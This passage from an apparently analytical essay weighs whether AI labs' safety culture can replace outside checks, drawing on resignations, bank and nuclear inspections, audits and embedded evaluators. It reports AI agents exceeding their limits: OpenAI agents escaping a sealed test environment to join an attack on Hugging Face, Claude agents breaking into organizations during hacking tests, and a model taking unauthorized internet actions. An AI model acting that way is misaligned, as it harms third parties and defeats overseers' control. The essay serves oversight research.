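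A fair comparison also has to account for how many times something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's July review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 50,000, the 700 that joined the attack were about 1 in 71. But these rates measure different things. OpenAI's agents drew each other in, so the 700 were closer to one accident than to 700 separate ones. They also had to break out of a sealed environment, whereas Claude found the connection open. Anthropic's four incidents weren't independent either, because they all came from tests built by the same partner.

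Even perfect records wouldn't settle much with so few cases. Suppose the two companies were equally careful, ran equally risky tests equally often, and had five independent incidents between them. One company would have at least four of the five

(5 + 1 + 5 + 1) / 32 = 37.5%

of the time, just by chance.

The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it searched again. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A lab that never searches will report no incidents and would appear safest. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern.

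Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models, also had an incident. During one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately allowed it to access. Testing a model that can hack seems to be dangerous whatever the tester's motives or beliefs.

The incidents can still count against the strongest version of the claim, that a worried staff makes independent checks unnecessary, because testing it doesn't require ranking the labs. If it were true, Anthropic shouldn't have needed another company's accident to discover its own. Four or five cases are too few to show whether worry makes such accidents rarer.

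### The case for culture

Anthropic could probably have kept the break-ins quiet. The two affected organizations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed them, and no regulator was asking. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, told Irregular and the victims four days later, and published its account three days after that. Because disclosure could hurt the company, it is better evidence of sincere concern about risk than anything a candidate could say in a culture interview.

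Earlier, in February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a new model after noticing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. Both decisions slowed the company down, though few outsiders would have known if it had carried on. Anthropic thinks this work may have prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but hard to check.

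A cynic could answer that Anthropic was a few months from selling its shares, and that investors discovering a hidden break-in would have been very damaging. Its openness also had limits. U.S. Representative Casar (2026) complained to Dario Amodei that the company had withheld its logs and had not said how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year. He saw nothing in its answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

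OpenAI's openness is harder to credit to culture. It disclosed its role a day after it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, but it could hardly have kept that role secret. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Still, OpenAI didn't have to publish the advice its on-call staff gave on 27 June. It seems a company can be fairly candid even if its staff aren't unusually worried about AI risk.

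Anthropic may have done best when it corrected its own account of the incidents. In July it said that they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, and listed several ways in which they differed from OpenAI's. The evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic interpreted it in its own favor, much as the students who played plaintiffs and defendants did in their guesses. In September, after more experiments, Anthropic itself published a less flattering account, which said that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

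Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing files for METR. It might never have looked at those transcripts again without an outside review, and a company that cared less might not have disclosed what it found. Anthropic has since given six METR employees much the same access as its own risk staff and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR doesn't yet appear to have published its findings on the incidents. Its November report on Anthropic is a separate study of how AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

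## What resignations do and do not show

Some lab employees have left after giving up on making their company safer from the inside. A resignation is harder to fake than an answer in a culture interview, because the employee gives up a salary and often shares. But it is evidence about only one of the thousands of people a frontier lab employs.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues to start Anthropic. The founders say they wanted to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Amodei later told an interviewer that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people with their own vision should go and carry it out with colleagues they trust.

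OpenAI said at the time that it supported the move and that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. When Vox asked in 2023 about the split, OpenAI declined to comment.

The founders gave up senior jobs at OpenAI, a leading lab, for a company that might have failed. That company later made them billionaires, so their departure is better evidence that they disagreed with OpenAI than that they were willing to lose money over the disagreement.

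### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024. He said he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI wanted departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

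The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. Within days the company dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but his refusal was still a costly signal because he couldn't have known he would keep them.

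Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned that same month and described the company very differently. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and promised to do it. Sutskever wrote his statement while the non-disparagement terms were still in force, so we can't tell how freely he was speaking.

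The same problem applies to everyone who left OpenAI quietly before then. Some were probably content, and others may have been protecting their shares. Anthropic had a milder version of the practice. One of its co-founders said in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, though these were not tied to shares. He said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

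On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. They pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover people who report something illegal, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to do four things:

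- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization.
- Allow current and former staff to criticize the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was important, and already had an anonymous hotline. The four requests would make it easier for worried staff to speak up but would not let them stop a release, so a company that granted them all would still need someone with the authority to act on staff concerns.

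### Mrinank Sharma

On 9 February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted his resignation letter, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes at length. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions," in himself and at Anthropic. But he also said he had achieved what he wanted there, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and hoped to study poetry.

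Sharma's resignation letter didn't name any decision he objected to, and he saw the same pressures throughout society as at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, The Decoder took the letter to mean that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. Two weeks later the company dropped its promise to pause, which seems to support that interpretation. But in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma explained that he had only wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly" and hadn't expected so much attention.

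Anthropic had not commented when Business Today published *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns*. The headline overstates his role, since he led one research team. It is also unclear how much leaving cost him, because he had probably earned a good many shares after two years.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

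Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Unlike Kokotajlo, he lost them. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he seems unlikely to have criticized Anthropic to benefit a competitor he had invested in, because he attacked OpenAI in the same posts.

He faulted OpenAI for taking the danger too lightly and Anthropic for racing although it understood the danger. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). For belief to replace controls, people must widely share it and it must lead to restraint. By his account, OpenAI fails the first condition, while Anthropic meets the first but fails the second.

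Coxon's testimony is some of the most direct against the claim that belief can replace formal controls, because he worked at both companies and thinks one of them does have the belief. But he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He expected it would have to, since a company under pressure to race must cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. His charge against Anthropic is therefore partly a prediction, and he had only four months to observe the company.

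Neither company immediately responded to Huamani's (2026) request for comment for *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said. The full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, is more hopeful than most of the headlines about it. Coxon thought that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more realistic for American labs to agree on a pace.

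### Shaya Zarkesh

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon but waited three months to explain why. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) calls himself an early employee, although he joined in October 2024, when Anthropic already had about 900 people. He came to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

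He still thinks that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he objects that altruistic staff find the argument about less careful rivals persuasive, which makes compromising on safety easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by how reluctant the company seemed to make any decision that risked putting it behind.

Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of other labs, because it justifies its speed largely by distrusting them. He saw the same thing in individuals, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. While at Anthropic he had called its culture a "hive mind," according to the Chinese site ITHome, which relayed a Business Insider report on his letter. Even so, he didn't recognise how distorted his own reasoning had become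 until he left.

This fits the experiments on self-serving bias fairly closely, including the finding that people can see the bias in others but not in themselves. It also suggests that honest staff may be unable to report the problem while they still work there. However, leaving creates its own bias, because a man who has left a company worth more than a trillion dollars has a strong reason to believe he was right to go. Zarkesh formed his current view during hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who may have corrected his old assumptions or given him new ones.

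Zarkesh praised Anthropic for accepting embedded evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He also praised OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, which labs normally keep secret. He noted that OpenAI might want to base a slowdown agreement on this measure because it would suit the company. Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered his letter publicly.

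### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Hirschman noticed that exit sometimes reduces the pressure on a company to improve. Economists usually expect it to increase that pressure, because the company must improve to win back the customers or workers it loses.

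Albert Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who minded most about late trains switched to lorries. Losing them did the railway little harm because the government covered its losses, and they were the people who would have complained loudest. He thought something similar happened when parents who cared a lot about education moved their children out of a declining state school.

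A lab can lose its internal critics through resignations. The employee most likely to resign over a dangerous release is also the one most likely to have argued against it. Her replacement will probably object less, particularly if people who share her fears no longer apply. The lab may then seem calmer and more united, even though its models are no safer.

Departures from OpenAI may partly explain the contrast that Coxon described. Anthropic's founders left first, Leike joined them within two weeks of resigning, and Coxon moved in 2026. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Pay and prestige must explain some of these moves. But if people worried about AI risk were more likely than their colleagues to move, the moves reduced the share of worried staff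 at OpenAI and brought worried staff to Anthropic.

In Hirschman's usual case, a customer who leaves a bad railway no longer suffers from it, but someone who leaves an AI lab because she fears extinction is in as much danger as before. Hirschman discussed such cases too, and thought the real choice there was between complaining from inside and complaining from outside. Coxon chose to complain from outside, as did Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to campaign for holding AI companies accountable. Coxon's first post reached more than 100 million people.

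Employees who leave one at a time also give up the power to refuse together. In Vojta Kovarik's example, a company replaces one engineer who refuses but can't continue if all ten do. If the three most worried engineers resign three months apart, the company has to replace only one at a time, and the remaining seven are less likely to refuse. Kokotajlo described something like this at OpenAI, where he said people had given up individually and hadn't coordinated their departures.

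### Counting departures

Anthropic would lose many people every year even if nobody had any complaint about safety. SignalFire found that 80% of its recruits and 67% of OpenAI's were still there after two years, which corresponds to about 11% and 18% leaving each year. Between February and September 2026, Anthropic grew from 2,500 to 5,300 people. With an average staff of 3,900, we would expect roughly

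3,900 × 0.106 × 8/12 ≈ 275

departures in those eight months. The true number may be lower, because half of the staff were new and had good reason to wait for their first shares. At least four people who left in that period publicly raised concerns about AI risk: Sharma, Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh. That is about 1.5% of the expected departures.

We can't infer that the others left happily. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto argues that there are many people like Coxon, but that the news mostly covers moves between AI companies and misses people who leave the industry for good. This is plausible, but we would have to ask people who left silently to count how many did so for the same reason as Coxon.

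News reports can also make unrelated departures look like a pattern. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mentioned three people besides Sharma who had recently left Anthropic. Two of them, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, said they were going to "start something new," according to VKTR. The third, the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, joined OpenAI, a move that is hard to read as a protest against insufficient caution.

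The best count of departures from safety work covers OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. At OpenAI's usual rate, we would expect five or six of 30 people to leave in a year. If each person decided independently, the chance of losing at least 14 would be about 0.03%.

They didn't decide independently, since OpenAI had dissolved one of their teams and several leaders had left. Kokotajlo was also a critic, and his figures were approximate. Still, ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for losing nearly half the group. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for Anthropic, where Zarkesh says few people leave. The number of resignations from its safety teams would be much more informative than any letter, if the company also published the size of those teams and how many people left other departments.

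### Why a careful lab may lose more people

We couldn't determine which lab was safer even from an accurate count of protest resignations. The number depends on how many employees are worried as well as on how badly the company behaves, as these invented figures show.

| | Careless lab | Careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deeply worried about AI | 20 | 600 |
| Share of the worried who quit in protest each year | 10% | 0.5% |
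| Protest resignations each year | 2 | 3 |

Worried staff are twenty times more likely to quit the careless lab than the careful one, but the careful lab has more resignations. A lab where nobody worried would have none. Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind before Coxon, with most of the criticism aimed at OpenAI. That could mean Anthropic behaved better, that its staff were more loyal, or that people waited because share prices were rising.

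The reasons people give for resigning are more useful than the number of resignations. If a former employee says that her manager removed a failed test result from a report, outsiders can investigate. Sharma said nothing that specific. Leike's complaint about computing power was much more specific, and other people familiar with the team's work later supported it.

People who leave also disagree about what would be better. Leike, Scandinaro and Coxon each moved from one frontier lab to another, and Sutskever founded a new one, Safe Superintelligence. They may each have had good reasons, but a person who joins another lab evidently doesn't think that building frontier AI is always wrong. The founders of Anthropic created a strong competitor to the company they had left, which, in a race, may add to the pressure on everyone else to cut corners.

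### The people who stay

Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear and have stayed. They may be right to, because persuading a manager to delay a launch for two weeks can do more good than writing a letter that everyone forgets. Outsiders would rarely hear about such persuasion. Worried people who had stayed long enough to earn their colleagues' trust may have strongly influenced Anthropic's decisions to pause some of its riskier training and delay its next large run.

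But staying can also make dissent ineffective. Hirschman described officials in President Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs, hoping to influence it. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and gave them a recognised role as doubters. Johnson reportedly greeted Bill Moyers at one meeting as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The bombing continued, and the other officials could feel that they had heard the case against it.

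Hirschman thought loyalty was useful because it kept people in an organization long enough to complain, but that their complaints had more influence if they might really leave. Officials in Johnson's position knew hardly anyone resigned in protest. Coxon's departure may therefore have given the worried people he left behind more influence, since Anthropic's leaders now know how much a resignation can hurt them. The leaders could also respond by hiring people less likely to resign, which would leave the company with fewer protests and less of the belief in AI risk that it relies on.

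## Whether outsiders can verify what a company believes

Former employees can tell outsiders something about a lab's culture, but few of them speak publicly and they often disagree. A regulator also needs to know whether the thousands of people still at the lab take the danger seriously. Nobody can observe beliefs directly, so the regulator has to infer them from what the company says and does and from what inspectors see when they visit. Bank and nuclear regulators have tried to inspect culture for years, with mixed results.

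### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker can make it without effort or expense and faces no penalty for lying. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, and that listeners can learn more from it when the speaker's interests are closer to their own. A lab and a regulator both want to avoid a catastrophe, so the lab has little reason to lie about a danger that would destroy them both. They are more likely to disagree about whether a small risk justifies a three-month delay, so the regulator should be more sceptical when the lab says a risk is small.

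Costly signals are more convincing. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of how they work, a degree can help employers identify able workers even if it teaches them nothing, because able people find it easier to get one. Spending money is often a poor signal of what a rich company believes. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic had many times that amount available even before its share sale, so it could afford this for the publicity alone. Accepting an outside evaluator who can publish her findings is a better signal, because doing so is riskier for a lab with more to hide.

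Some invented rates show how much the difference matters. Suppose an outsider thinks at first that a lab is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about safety. If 99% of sincere labs and 90% of insincere ones would publish a safety pledge, the chance that a lab with a pledge is sincere is

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%.

If 80% of sincere labs and 30% of insincere ones would accept an evaluator who is free to publish, the chance that a lab with such an evaluator is sincere is

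0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 73%.

The table adds an evaluator who needs the lab's permission to publish. All the rates are invented.

| What the lab might do | Sincere labs that would | Insincere labs that would | Chance it is sincere if it does | Chance it is sincere if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety pledge | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Accept an evaluator who needs permission to publish | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
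| Accept an evaluator who is free to publish | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |

A lab's refusal to make a safety pledge usually tells outsiders more about what it believes than a pledge would. Letting in an outside evaluator is hardly better evidence than a pledge if she needs permission to publish, so the terms of her contract matter more than the fact that the lab let her in.

Signals also become less informative when refusing to send them is embarrassing. OpenAI has said that its outside assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It signed the accord about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If such pressure raised the share of insincere labs that accept a free evaluator from 30% to 60%, acceptance would raise an outsider's estimate that a lab is sincere to only 57%.

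### Psychologists in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank has probably gone furthest in inspecting culture directly. After the 2008 financial crisis it hired organizational psychologists, who from about 2011 examined how the boards of banks and insurers behaved. They read minutes, handed out questionnaires, interviewed directors and managers individually, and sat in on board meetings. They looked for patterns such as a chief executive who dominated the discussion, or directors who didn't express their doubts. They compared culture to an iceberg, with behaviour above the water and group dynamics and attitudes below it.

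This approach is sensible because it mostly doesn't rely on people to describe their own beliefs accurately. An inspector at a lab could watch a release meeting and note whether anyone objected and whether the objection changed anything. But directors know when a supervisor is in the room and may act differently. Hospital staff, for example, used soap and gel dispensers far more often when an auditor was in view.

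In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, paid €775 million to settle a case over its failure to prevent money laundering between 2010 and 2016. Prosecutors said the bank had put business ahead of compliance. ABN Amro paid €480 million in a similar case in 2021. These failures overlapped with the years of culture supervision, but the Dutch central bank keeps its findings about individual banks confidential. The psychologists may have missed the problem, looked at other parts of the banks, or given warnings that the banks ignored. The public can't tell which, so the inspections did little to help outsiders check the banks' culture, even if the regulator learned a lot from them.

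In August 2017, Australia's financial intelligence agency accused Commonwealth Bank of reporting more than 53,000 large cash deposits late. The banking regulator appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel studied internal documents and past decisions and interviewed directors and staff. In its report, published in May 2018, it concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. It described complacency, slow reactions to problems and a collegial atmosphere in which people trusted their colleagues so much that they seldom challenged them.

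Anthropic tells job applicants that it is a high-trust organization, and people at the bank might have said the same of their employer. The panel found that trust and good intentions at the bank had made it easier for problems to go unchallenged.

The panel also began its work after the scandal, when harmful habits were easier to identify. The regulator had supervised the bank throughout the period of the late reports, and the panel's chairman had run the regulator until 2014. In response to the inquiry, the regulator raised the bank's capital requirement by A$1 billion and had an independent reviewer follow the bank's progress. It removed the last of the extra requirement in 2022, after the bank had completed the work. A regulator can therefore act on a judgement about culture, though this one did so only after a scandal and took about four years to be satisfied with the repairs.

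In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority planned a broader review of whether banks' programmes for changing their culture were working, but it dropped the review at the end of that year. It said that culture differed too much between banks and that it would do better to deal with each one individually. Some politicians suspected government pressure, which the regulator denied. The regulator's explanation is plausible, but its decision left no published comparison of the banks. A regulator comparing culture at OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same difficulty, and would have only a handful of companies to compare.

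### The hole in the reactor lid

Nuclear inspectors had better access than the bank supervisors and still missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse power plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a hole about the size of a football. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressure there, and it wasn't designed to do that.

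The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at American plants, much as Naval Reactors keeps representatives at shipyards. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant knew that acid deposits had collected on the reactor's lid. A photograph from 2000 showed rust-coloured streaks on it, and the plant was changing clogged air filters far more often than usual. Each sign had an innocent explanation, nobody connected them, and the plant's official performance indicators were good.

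NRC headquarters also agreed to a later inspection. In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found at another plant, NRC staff drafted an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to save the company money, although the agency's chairman disputed this. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and paid $28 million.

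In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed managers who had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required. The NRC then looked for ways to notice such attitudes earlier. From 2006 its inspectors recorded whether weaknesses in culture, such as a failure to question an odd result, had contributed to the faults they found. If the same weakness kept appearing, the agency could ask the plant to have its safety culture assessed. In 2011 the NRC published a policy that lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The policy sets out what the agency expects, but it isn't a regulation, so the NRC can't fine anyone for breaking it.

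Recorded faults give inspectors firmer evidence of culture than a survey does, and a lab's evaluators could sort its incidents in the same way. But an inspector who finds few faults has little evidence about culture, and before 2002 inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were missing the faults.

### What a published policy can show

Most outsiders have no access to an AI company and must judge its culture from documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, for a version of its policy that still contained the promise to pause. The median was 18%.

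Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether the company builds awareness of risk into daily work, and whether staff can safely report problems. On awareness of risk, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because its policy mentions safety drills, interviews with engineers and making risk part of everyday work. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%, Anthropic for promising regular training in information security and xAI for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

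These scores bear little relation to what insiders say. Anthropic's staff are by most accounts unusually worried about catastrophe, but a promise of security training doesn't reveal that. xAI did as well as Anthropic on this criterion, though one former employee said the company had no safety at all. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises, and that outsiders can't tell which without an independent audit. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect.

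Published text is better for checking whether a company has limited its own future choices. Anthropic scored 90% on reporting problems because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no agreements that would stop former staff from raising safety concerns. Someone could later catch the company breaking these promises. But all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. In the invented example, accepting an evaluator was a useful signal because the evaluator could publish without interference.

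### What a full audit would look like

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits of whole companies as well as individual models. Auditors would interview staff and examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how the company made decisions. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, monitor fast-changing systems automatically, and reassess after a major release or serious incident.

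The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more private information and a broader view of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Auditors could rule out a major deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty, which is one of the things outsiders want the audit to establish.

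Many of the paper's contributors work at organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They stand to benefit from more assessments, but they also know best what companies refuse to show.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Before September 2026 the labs kept tighter control over outside evaluators. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR published in June (METR, 2026). The terms were less restrictive for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on private access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

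The attack on Hugging Face changed what evaluators asked for. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms, such as how staff respond to worrying behaviour, as on the model. An evaluator who works in the company's office may see these procedures and norms in practice, which testing the model from outside almost certainly won't reveal.

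Amodei and Altman both promised such access in September, but the negotiations were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and its terms for METR are the most generous so far. It has also set up two lower tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio started at this tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

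OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, due to start in early December. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

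| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests |
| What it can publish | Its findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with confidential details redacted | Results on released models only, with non-public details redacted |
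| What it can say about the limits | It can publicly question redactions | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |

Under the other two arrangements, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it fell well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised.

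The rules about talking to staff matter most for learning what people at OpenAI believe. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might see what employees say to each other.

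OpenAI has replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Some limits are reasonable, because an evaluator who repeated every casual conversation could spread false rumours. But an engineer who wants to report a suppressed test result may keep quiet if her employer has to know about the conversation first.

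Employees may be afraid to speak to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but such fear would make staff interviews less informative either way. Staff belief complements outside audits because evaluators learn more from employees who care enough to talk and feel safe doing so.

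### When an evaluator read the private version

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which was separate from the embedded programme, is the best example of what access can reveal. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

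In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two and how unsure the company was, which only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out.

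The study also gives reason for caution about polling staff. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. A quick poll about the chance of extinction should probably be treated the same way.

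Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence behind them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse.

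McCandlish may well be right, but a lab would redact this evidence whether it sincerely feared a race or only wanted to protect its business, so the public can learn almost nothing from the redactions about which kind of lab Anthropic is. The public has to trust METR instead, which is still better than trusting Anthropic alone because METR has much less to gain from a flattering answer.

### Ritual and dependence

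Sceptics doubt that more auditing would help. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure people without revealing much. Auditors often can't check the thing that matters, so they check whether the organization has a system for checking it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that AI audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

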